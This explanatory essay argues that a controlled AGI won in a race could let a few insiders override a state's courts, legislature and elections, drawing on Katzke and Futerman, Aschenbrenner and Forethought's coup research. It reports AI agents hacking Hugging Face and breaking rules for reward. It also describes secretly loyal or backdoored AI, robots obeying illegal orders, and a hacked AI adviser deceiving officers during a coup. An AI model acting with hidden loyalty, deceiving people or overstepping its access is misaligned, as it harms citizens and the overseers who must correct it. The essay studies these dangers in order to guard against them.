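# How a Race to AGI Could Endanger the Racing State's Own Political Order

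## What a race to AGI is and who urges it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A handful of companies, the best known of them American, are trying to build it, and some politicians, officials and company leaders want the United States to get there before China does. They see this as a matter of national survival because the first state with AGI might become too powerful for any other to resist. Most objections to such a race concern war between the racing states or humans losing control of AI. Another is that a state could win the race, keep its AGI obedient, and still lose the constitutional government it meant to defend, because the few people who command the AGI might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

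That objection concerns the state's political order, meaning the rules and institutions that decide who holds power and how others can remove them. In the United States these include elections, the courts and Congress's power to impeach. In China they lie largely inside the Communist Party. A political order can survive a lost war or a reversal of all the country's policies. A country can also lose it without being invaded, for instance when a president refuses to leave office at the end of a term.

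### AGI, superintelligence and race

Definitions of AGI differ mostly in how capable a machine must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares the machine with the most competent humans rather than with merely skilled ones. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that "human-level" is too vague because it leaves open which humans and which abilities. It instead requires autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks) together. The systems Aguirre considered in early 2025 each fell short on at least one of these. The combination would let a machine replace a worker outright instead of helping one. The political objection holds even under the lower standard, because a government could do without most of its clerks, analysts and investigators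 if it had machines as good as the people it already employs.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or simply superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation in most domains. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or field mice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short because an AGI could do AI research, and better systems would build still better ones in a loop known as an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production.

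Slogans for racing mostly use the term AGI, but the military argument for racing depends on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2025) therefore frame their analysis in *The Manhattan Trap* around superintelligence. They point out that with AGI, a state might gain more from spreading the technology through its economy than from inventing it first, and rivals could do the same.

A state races when it tries to reach AGI or superintelligence before its rivals and makes sacrifices for speed that it would otherwise avoid. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) infer that such a state will prioritize avoiding any rule that would slow its own frontier development and trying to slow its competitors. They add that a race needs a finishing line, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. In a race to AGI, that line is the point at which one state can dominate the rest. A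 government that only wants its industry to stay ahead of China's in technology generally is therefore competing but not racing. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought this milder aim was still the dominant one in American politics.

### The case for racing

The fullest statement of the case for racing to AGI is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published online in June 2024. Once superintelligence exists, Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to complete decades of military development in a few years. His example of such a lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which, by his estimate, the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of that of the Iraqi army, the fourth largest in the world. The ground war took 100 hours. He counts 292 coalition dead against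 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 lost coalition tanks against more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. A decisive military advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower every rival force, therefore requires a way to disarm a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would supply one through better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage them, and robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. This is probably the weakest part of the argument. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Katzke and Futerman, who grant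 the advantage for the sake of argument, say the leap in capability would have to be too sudden for rivals to catch up or stop it, and would have to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. If progress is gradual, other states run their own projects and keep rough parity.

Another argument for racing is that a rival will not stop. In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged that China could already make chips good enough for AGI, though at a higher cost. It had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and it could steal the key algorithms, or a finished model, from badly guarded American laboratories. He calls the hope of a treaty fanciful. Under the arms control of the 1980s, each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so cheating gained little. If a lead of a few months would be decisive, a secret crash programme would gain a cheat a great deal, and each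 side would know that the other knew this.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma in which two states each either race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. A state that races alone gets 4, and the one left behind gets 0. Whatever the other does, each state does better by racing (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Only the order of the numbers matters, and the argument depends heavily on ranking the lone winner's 4 above 3, which assumes that a state that wins alone is better off than one that has agreed with its rival to stop. If winning damages the winner enough to push the 4 below 3, each side does best to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

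Aschenbrenner, an advocate of racing, argues that democracies should win. A dictator with superintelligence, he writes, could field a robotic army and police that obey one person, and use machines to check each citizen for dissent. Coups and popular revolts, which have ended dictatorships in the past, would become impossible. He says he does not know what the right values are, American or otherwise, and prefers democracy because it can find and correct its mistakes. He also argues that a democratic alliance with a lead of two years, rather than two months, could pause for half a year at a dangerous moment to work on safety. Once it had clearly won, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules against proliferation, much as the United States did with nuclear technology.

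Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report two further arguments for racing. Proponents expect AGI to bring enormous gains in health and wealth, which delay would postpone. They also think safety research advances mainly by studying and using more capable models, which would mean that slowing down improves safety less than it seems to.

Aschenbrenner's point about the dictator, however, does not depend on the dictator being Chinese. An obedient robotic army would serve an American president equally well, and Aschenbrenner himself thinks the temptation would be terrible for anyone. He hopes Americans will resist it by relying on the wisdom of the Framers of their constitution.

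### Who has made it

The best-known official endorsement came on November 19, 2024, from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report, and they placed this among the ten most important of its 32 recommendations. The commission defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain and surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence.

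The name "Manhattan Project" is a little misleading. The US Army ran the original, which built the atomic bomb, whereas the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed giving the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense assign the sector a "DX" rating, which puts a project's orders at the front of the queue with suppliers. Both measures concern money and materials, and they leave open who would command the finished system.

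Company leaders have made similar arguments. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", as Katzke and Futerman note, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also linked a more democratic world to democracies winning the race. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan, and the president declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, while calls for a slowdown were in the news.

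It is much less clear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see no public sign that Beijing is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that much of the lobbying for a race comes from an industry that stands to gain from one, and they compare it to earlier cases in which interested groups exaggerated a foreign threat. This does not refute Aschenbrenner, who forecast that China would compete hard once its leaders grasped what AGI meant. But the idea of a rival that will not stop is so far partly a supposition, and loud American talk of racing could help make it true.

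### Where matters stand in late 2026

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many researchers now expect this within a decade, and a few maintain that AGI is already here. The laboratories watch most closely how much AI research their own systems can do, since an intelligence explosion would require AI that can improve AI. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported in September that leading laboratories consider self-improving models near.

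OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update of November 18, gives the most detailed figures. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks that its agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI says that people remain central to the work and that publishing the numbers does not mean it intends to pursue full self-improvement.

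Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over. Researchers have been slower to credit AI with ideas. Those who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, attributed every central idea to people. Those who did the same work on GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the update, said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent.

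Google's leaders may talk in a similar way. The personal blog post *2027* (therandomarchivist) quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on October 14 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Outsiders depend heavily on what the companies choose to disclose. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) presented a report on the laboratories' efforts that same day as a rare look inside.

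Private companies are doing this work, and the government is taking a growing interest in it. Washington controls exports of advanced chips and promises to clear away regulation, and in the autumn of 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies and named the head of a new Super Intelligence Force. The companies still own the models and employ the people who build them. Rendall and colleagues observe that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, allowing Nvidia's H200 chips into China under certain conditions, which is odd for a state that is racing in the strict sense.

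### An AGI that obeys

AGI is under control when it reliably does what the people who command it intend, whether or not their intentions are lawful. For example, an AGI that helps an official ignore a court ruling because he told it to is under control.

Loss of control is a different danger, in which the AI acts in ways its commanders did not intend and they can no longer constrain it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race make this both more likely and more harmful, since a sudden leap in capability would leave little time to develop methods of control. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that some current systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward, including reports on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

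The political objection to racing sets that danger aside and assumes that the AGI will obey. This makes the objection harder to answer, because better engineering will not remove a danger that remains even when the engineers have succeeded. Aguirre holds that many of the dangers do remain. The outcome then depends on who gives the orders, which Katzke and Futerman expect to be a single company, a project leader or one part of the national security establishment.

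## The argument that a controlled AGI can endanger the state that builds it

The expectation that so few people would command the finished system drives an argument that Katzke and Futerman make in *The Manhattan Trap*. They call their method an internal critique. They accept, without defending it, what the case for racing assumes, namely that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive, and then ask what else follows. In their view a state that wants to win must avoid provoking a war, keep control of what it builds, and finally survive owning it. The argument about survival has four steps:

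1. A system that can overpower any foreign army can also overpower any opposition at home.
2. Only a few people will command it.
3. Courts, legislatures and elections will not be able to restrain those people.
4. A race leaves too little time and openness to create restraints that could.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that liberal democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of whoever controls the system, and that a successful coup would become far more likely.

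*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, lists the institutions that the controllers of a superintelligence would outmatch, including the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the police. It asks how Congress could oversee an agency with such a system, or how a court could enforce a ruling against it, and concludes that limits on executive power would become advisory. Well-meaning controllers would not solve the problem, because a corrupt official or a skilled hacker could later take over what they had built.

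The argument also bears on whether racing is justified. Katzke and Futerman agree with Aschenbrenner that a world led by a democratic United States is better than one led by China or Russia. But if the project ends American democracy, it removes that reason for preferring an American victory. Katzke and Futerman add that even if a superintelligence could be compatible with democracy, voters would have no say over one that a state built quickly and in secret.

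Katzke and Futerman observe that we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and that a superintelligence would likewise need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. But an AI that can overrule its commanders is not fully under their control, so a state that insists on complete obedience gives up this safeguard.

### Older and stronger versions

The idea that some powers are too great for a constitution to contain is older than the current race. Katzke and Futerman take it from an article that the political scientist Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh published in *Isonomia Quarterly* in January 2024. Its title plays on that of Deudney's 2006 book *Bounding Power*, a study of republican thinking about security since the Greek city-states.

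Republicanism here means the tradition of protecting the public by dividing and limiting power, not the American party. Katzke and Futerman write that this tradition has kept despots in check, but that superintelligence would be so powerful that no limit on it seems credible. Rendall and colleagues quote Deudney and Singh as saying that it would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". If nothing could limit it, the best remaining hope would be an enlightened despot, which the American constitution was supposed to make unnecessary.

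The weak point is the step from very great power to unlimited power, though the argument requires only enough power to defeat one country's institutions. A superintelligence would run in data centres that need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and for now people supply all three. Whoever can cut off the electricity still has some say over the people who give the orders. How long that lasts depends on how soon robots can do the same work, which nobody knows.

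Aguirre does not expect the state that builds AGI to control it, or the society with the most AGI to gain the most power, though he says racing governments tacitly assume both. He thinks that as AI takes over economic and social activity, power will gather in a few giant companies that do not answer to the public, and that these companies may effectively take over governments or be taken over by them. He also describes how AI-generated persuasion could more slowly damage public debate and elections until democratic institutions lose their credibility and something else replaces them, without anyone planning a coup.

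Aguirre suggests asking whether AGI would make any such danger possible on a new scale, whether anyone would benefit from it, and whether institutions exist that would prevent it. He thinks there is a big problem wherever the answers are yes, yes and no. Few people would dispute the first two answers for a seizure of power, so most of the disagreement is about whether existing institutions could stop it.

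The most sweeping claim comes from *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It argues that the first superintelligence will by default lead to a de facto global dictatorship, even if a democracy builds it and the system is aligned. The essay imagines that DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president orders the army to capture the data centres, but the system defeats the army. Congress demands that DARPA hand the system over, and DARPA refuses. In this scenario, democracy would survive only if whoever controls the superintelligence allowed it to.

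This shows that the programme head *could* rule if the system has the powers assumed, but not that he would. He might hand the system over or use it to defend the constitution, and the essay does not estimate how likely that is. It does describe two ways this danger might be avoided, though neither clearly works. Progress might be slow and control widely shared, or the superintelligence might itself protect democracy by refusing orders that violate people's liberties. But such a system would have to resist its own operators, so nobody could correct a mistake in its design.

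Still, the republican tradition makes the essay's claim stronger than it looks. On that view, people who live at a master's mercy are not free, however kind the master is. One programme head's restraint would also not end the danger, because each successor would face the same temptation.

### Strength abroad and strength at home

Katzke and Futerman assume that an advantage abroad becomes an advantage at home almost automatically. Their 2025 article opens with the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, which gives reason to doubt this. The monopoly frightened other governments but gave President Truman no hold over Congress. He could not use an atomic bomb to arrest a senator or break a strike, and using one on an American city would have destroyed part of the country he governed.

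Some of the weapons in Aschenbrenner's forecast, such as sensors that find submarines and factories that make missile interceptors, would be of little use against a defiant court. Others, such as drone swarms and robotic police, would work very well at home. General ability would carry over to domestic use most easily, since a superintelligence that could design the first kind of weapon could presumably design the second. It could also watch, hack and persuade. Aguirre expects AGI to enable mass surveillance and manipulation that governments or private interests could use against a population.

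A larger problem is that Congress and the courts depend partly on people in the army being willing to refuse orders. The US Army is already strong enough to defeat both. One reason no president has ordered it to is that the order would have to pass through thousands of people, many of whom would refuse. *Liberty by Design*, an essay on automating the economy and government, makes the same point about institutions in general, arguing that employees may refuse unethical tasks or alert the public and that most soldiers would not fire on civilians. A commander with a fully automated force would not face these limits.

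The danger at home therefore depends on how far the controllers can do without other people. If a superintelligence designs superb weapons but human soldiers operate them, its controllers might have a decisive advantage over China and very little over Americans. But the danger also arrives earlier, because replacing soldiers and police with machines no more capable than they are would already remove the people who might have refused. Unlike Katzke and Futerman, I would therefore say that an AGI threatens domestic opposition to the extent that it lets its commanders act without anyone else's consent.

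### How few people would command it

Katzke and Futerman say little to defend their view that so few people would command the system. The best support comes from their discussion of spying. To stop a rival from stealing a finished model, a state would have to cut its systems off from outside networks, watch its staff closely and centralise the work to an extreme degree. Katzke and Futerman worry that this would make the project easier to destroy in a single attack. It would also mean that fewer people could see what the system was doing and for whom.

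In 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, warned Elon Musk in a memo against a structure that would let him "become a dictator if you chose to", according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. OpenAI had nothing like AGI at the time. The memo is evidence that insiders saw ownership and board seats as a possible route to sole control, but not that anyone would have taken it.

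However, a president may have legal authority over a system that he cannot operate and that an engineer with no authority can tamper with. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, warn of "snap coups" in which an engineer or a hacker plants a backdoor, a hidden way to take control. Requiring many people to approve each order makes a seizure by the project's leader harder, but if the project gives all of them deep access, it also creates more chances to plant a backdoor.

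Several companies could also hold one another in check. The forum essay says this would work only if control were widely distributed at every stage and no new generation of AI were strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. It says developers are unlikely to distribute control, because the best models need expensive hardware and companies profit by keeping control of them. Distributing control would also give more people access to dangerous abilities.

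*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, accepts that no one should give strangers tools that help to make a pathogen, but still favours plurality. It argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier of AI but not at centralisation, because an authoritarian state faces no domestic penalty for concentrating power. This is a good reason for a democracy not to copy its rival, but it is not evidence that many separate projects would be faster than one.

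Advocates of racing cannot easily rely on competition between American companies to keep any one of them from becoming too powerful. A decisive lead over China requires a sudden leap, which would probably also put one American laboratory far ahead of the others. If progress is gradual enough for the laboratories to balance one another, China can probably keep up too.

### What racing adds

A state could face this danger even without a rival. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society remain in balance. They argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Better surveillance and control could produce a "despotic Leviathan", or private actors with AGI could erode the state's legitimacy and leave an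 "absent Leviathan". One route they examine is automating decisions that officials now make at their own discretion, which a government might do merely to save money.

Katzke and Futerman's claim that no constitution could contain superintelligence also applies however slowly superintelligence is developed. It is an argument against building superintelligence at all, and they want the United States and China to agree not to build it. The case against racing in particular therefore depends on the dangers that haste and secrecy add.

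They say that a system developed in a race would "necessarily" be developed quickly, in secret and without public input. That claim is too strong, because companies still sell their models to the public. But secrecy would probably grow if officials believed that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

Such a project could be hidden from the public even if a rival could see it. Katzke and Futerman therefore do not contradict themselves when they doubt that the United States could hide it from China, which could track its energy use and its researchers. Soviet spies reported on the Manhattan Project while most members of Congress knew nothing about it. A foreign intelligence service mainly needs to learn that a project exists and how far along it is, whereas a legislature that wants to restrain the project has to know who can give it orders.

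Aschenbrenner answers that a comfortable lead would give a government time, which it could presumably use to pass new laws as well as to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival would refrain from attacking only if it thought it might win the race itself. That implies a close race, in which no state has a comfortable lead.

Racing also affects what happens after victory. Aguirre sees four ways for a race to end: someone stops it by agreement or by force, one side wins, the racers destroy each other's capacity to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. To win, he points out, a state must both get AGI first and stop everyone else from getting it. The winning state would therefore have a lasting reason to keep its most coercive systems running and the people who command them in place.

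### If the advantage is never decisive

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon doubts that AGI would give a state a decisive advantage. He contends that it will not allow a state to destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal in one strike, or to build a perfect defence against such an arsenal. Both tasks are enormously complex, and nobody can test them under real conditions. The defender can use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a state with a huge lead in wealth and conventional weapons could not safely invade a nuclear peer.

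Fearon also asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that is by hypothesis beyond our conception. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This answer leaves the possibility open but does not explain how a superintelligence would get past the decoys.

If Fearon is right, Katzke and Futerman's critique loses its starting assumption, and advocates of racing lose their main reason to race. The danger at home could remain, because a government would need far less capability to overpower its own courts and legislature than to destroy China's submarines and mobile launchers. A state could spend heavily on a race, fail to gain the advantage it wanted, and still give its leaders enough automated force to rule without consent. Domestic opponents would have a better chance against a weaker AGI, though,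 especially if parts of the armed forces or rival companies had comparable systems.

Beliefs about AGI could matter as much as its capabilities. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability between states depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, so fear of a disarming strike might provoke a war even if the strike is impossible. Similarly, officials inside a state may not resist if they think resistance is hopeless.

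Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups, who might use AGI to make weapons of mass destruction or undermine social cohesion. The more seriously a government takes that threat, the stronger its case for keeping AGI in a few hands, which the argument about insiders warns against.

### How it differs from other dangers

This danger differs from loss of control because insiders who seize power with an AGI need it to obey them. Amadori and colleagues place such seizures within what they call the dominance doctrine, the view that the first to build superintelligence will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. They say that a state that wins this way may not remain stable, especially if it is a democracy.

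If a backdoor makes an AI secretly serve one of its engineers, the president has lost control of it but the engineer has not. This case belongs with seizures of power because a person ends up ruling, and because research that makes AI more obedient would also help the engineer.

The slow loss of human influence has no such winner, because presidents and company leaders would eventually lose their power along with everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others that Amadori and colleagues quote, describes institutions drifting away from human interests until people can no longer command resources or influence events. The giant companies Aguirre describes could lead to either outcome, depending on whether their owners still make the decisions.

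Racing is supposed to prevent rule by a foreign winner, and that danger remains a real reason to race. Someone who thinks that China is likely to build superintelligence first, and that American institutions have a fair chance of restraining an American one, could accept much of Katzke and Futerman's argument and still want to race. Katzke and Futerman argue that a Chinese victory is only one way authoritarianism could replace liberal democracy.

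Recent work on the race has paid little attention to this danger. Rendall and colleagues, writing for international relations scholars in October 2026, name three risks: a rival could overtake the United States, the race could start a war, and humans could lose control of AI. Their list omits the danger from insiders. In one sentence, citing Katzke and Futerman, they say that an American monopoly could empower "internal dictators", but only in reply to Aschenbrenner. The RAND collection's editors explain in a footnote that "stability" in its papers generally refers to conflict between states, though they grant that AGI may also have profound effects on institutions. Neither work gives a reason to think that those institutions would survive such effects.

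## Coups, self-coups and how few people they would need

Small groups have overthrown many governments, but nearly all of these groups needed help from many more people. AI might let an insider, meaning someone with lawful authority over an AGI project or its systems, do without most of that help.

### Coup, self-coup and backsliding

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, usually from within the state. Its leaders are often senior officers, since they already command troops. In July 2023, for example, the general who commanded Niger's presidential guard detained the president and took power.

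A self-coup is an illegal seizure of further power by someone who already governs. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, carried one out in April 1992 when he closed Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's support.

Backsliding happens when elected leaders gradually dismantle checks on power, often by legal means. A governing party might fill the courts with its supporters and rewrite the election rules, with a majority in parliament voting for each step. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, gives Hungary as a recent example in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

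Hugo Chávez of Venezuela tried more than one of these methods. As a lieutenant colonel he led a failed coup in 1992 and went to prison. He won the presidency in 1998 and then spent years weakening the courts and the legislature. Officers removed him in another coup in 2002, but he was back within two days. Davidson considers Venezuela the best example of the whole process, because it had been a healthy democracy for decades and by 2020 most observers regarded it as authoritarian.

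Backsliding turns into a self-coup when the leader breaks the law to get past a check that still works. It is often hard to say when that happens, and Davidson calls the whole process an "executive coup". AI could make the two harder to tell apart. Suppose a president orders that all military robots obey him personally, and the courts allow it. He has not staged a self-coup, because he has broken no law, but he could now use the robots to stage one at any time.

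Not every armed revolt is a coup. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his men towards Moscow in June 2023, he said he wanted to remove Russia's military chiefs, not its president. He gave up within a day, so nobody can be sure whether he would have tried to take power.

Backsliding now affects far more people than coups do. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites figures from V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on how democratic they are. Almost 40% of the world's population lives in countries that are becoming more autocratic, and only about 5% in countries becoming more democratic. V-Dem also counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first time in twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies.

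### Why plotters need other people

Davidson's account of military coups comes from the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Few officers want to fight their own countrymen, and all want to be on the winning side.

Suppose an officer prefers the government to the plotters. Siding with the government is worth 3 to him if it wins, siding with the plotters is worth 2 if they win, and being on the losing side is worth 0. If he thinks the plotters will win with probability *p*, backing them is worth 2*p* and backing the government is worth 3(1 − *p*), so he will back the plotters once *p* rises above 0.6. The numbers are only illustrative, but when officers reason this way, a coup can succeed even if most of them would rather it failed.

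Before a coup, officers who hate the government still obey it because they expect their colleagues to do the same. The plotters have to change that expectation quickly. They often seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, without exaggerating so much that nobody believes it. They also occupy important buildings, and each hour without resistance makes their claim more believable. Plotters also commonly call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone there has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

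A minority can win this way. Davidson imagines plotters with a tenth of the army facing a majority that still prefers the government. If those in the majority do not know how many others agree with them, each may decide it is safer to keep quiet. In Niger, the army's command said it would support the presidential guard's coup to avoid bloodshed between the forces. Governments can use the same method. When officers seized the Spanish parliament in February 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to defend the constitution, and the coup collapsed by the next day.

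Singh finds that rank matters for the same reason. Coup attempts led by generals succeed most often, followed by those led by middle-ranking officers, then those led by junior officers and enlisted men. A sergeant can't summon the other commanders as a general can, and has to convince them from outside.

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, political scientists whose dataset many researchers use, count 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010. In 227 of them, about half, the plotters held power for at least a week, which is Powell and Thyne's test of success. Coups have become less common since the 1960s, although a series of them in Africa since 2020 has interrupted the decline. They are very rare in robust democracies, and Davidson says this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

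Even successful plotters need the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that had to hand back power because so many people were unhappy with how it ran the country. A government that could replace its critics with machines would be under less pressure to give up power.

### How AI could replace them

The fullest account of how AI could change coups is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. They acknowledge that this is far beyond the systems of April 2025, but note that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. They estimate that by 2030 an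 AI company could run millions or billions of copies of such AI. They worry most about singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

Singular loyalty means that AI systems openly obey one leader rather than the law or an institution. A dictator needs the support of the people who work for him, but machines could obey him unconditionally. Such loyalty could come about without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military facing a rival power hurries to replace soldiers with robots, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some cases. A race with China would create the same pressure to automate quickly.

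It is also hard to say what the designers should have done. Laws, orders and moral norms often conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal. Davidson thinks American law might even allow robots that simply follow the president's orders, because the framers did not anticipate robot armies, though he believes this would violate the Constitution's spirit. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves questions of legality to human operators, so robots that obey without question might look like a continuation of normal practice.

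An AI system is secretly loyal if it covertly serves someone other than the people it appears to serve. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely to create such systems. A president has less need for secrecy because he can claim that the government's systems ought to obey him. Researchers can already train AI to deceive its users, but the deception is basic and easy to discover, and it would be very difficult to corrupt a prominent system without anyone noticing. If AI systems took over the research, fewer employees would be able to notice. A chief executive could order the company's AI to make its successors loyal to him, and the government might later buy those successors. Government examiners might miss the loyalty if their own AI was weaker than the company's or if the company restricted what they could inspect. But Davidson and his colleagues acknowledge that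 methods of detection will improve too, and nobody knows whether concealment or detection will have the advantage.

Exclusive access means a few people can use much more capable AI than anyone else. If everyone had AI equally good at planning a coup, the plotters' opponents could use it to stop them. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink. Training costs are rising, and one estimate puts the largest run at more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The first company to automate its research could also pull far ahead, and governments may merge projects for security. Within each project, managers will probably restrict the most dangerous abilities to a small group, but a chief executive or head of state could demand access anyway. If AI systems replaced the human researchers, senior leaders might be the only people left with access to the best models.

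These dangers can reinforce one another, as Forethought illustrates with an imaginary American project in 2030. Its leader, Nathan Reeves, replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he has the systems make all later models secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside the project can detect this because they have less capable AI. The military adopts the new models, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House.

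Reeves begins with lawful authority and a fear that many people would share, which makes him more believable than a villain who wanted to rule from the start. But the story also requires every safeguard to fail: the researchers he replaces do not stop him, the military relies on a single project, and its testers find nothing. The story shows that such a coup is possible in principle but gives little evidence of how likely one is.

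A plot would not need all of these advantages. Davidson thinks singular loyalty would be enough for a head of government, who would need no brilliant strategy once the military's robots were obedient to the office-holder. Davidson is much less sure that exclusive access would be enough without loyal systems in the army or government. The plotters would then need a superintelligence to design new weapons and a few automated factories to build them, and he calls such claims about superintelligence "sci-fi-esque".

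### Force and slower routes

Forethought describes four ways to gain control of military AI. The military might give its systems a flawed command structure, so that they obey one leader's illegal orders. Those systems might be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. A plotter with superior hacking abilities could take them over, or could have AI build a private force before anyone noticed. Only the private force would work in a country whose army was still made up of people. It is also the least plausible route, because building enough weapons to defeat an army takes factories, materials and electricity, all of which are difficult to hide. Davidson and his colleagues answer that a company whose robots already dominated industry could convert its factories quickly, so it would have little to hide until the last moment.

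Davidson suggests that a plotter could seize power with 10% of an army's AI systems if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This resembles Singh's coordination game, except that human officers can change their minds when a king appears on television to oppose the coup, and robots loyal to the plotter would not. As a precaution, designers might tell military robots to stay idle whenever it is unclear who has legal authority, but this would give a plotter the passive majority that he would otherwise have to create by bluffing.

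AI could also help with an old-fashioned coup. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters who hacked the adviser could have it tell every officer at the same moment that the coup had broad support and had already succeeded. This would be far more effective than seizing a radio station, because officers would hear the news from a source they already trusted.

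An elected leader could take power more gradually, without using robots. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and enforce minor laws against his opponents while ignoring the same offences by his supporters. He could replace officials who might refuse orders or alert the public, including those who run elections. Forethought also compares AI revenue to the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil or minerals become less accountable because they do not depend on taxing their citizens. A government that drew most of its money from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered.

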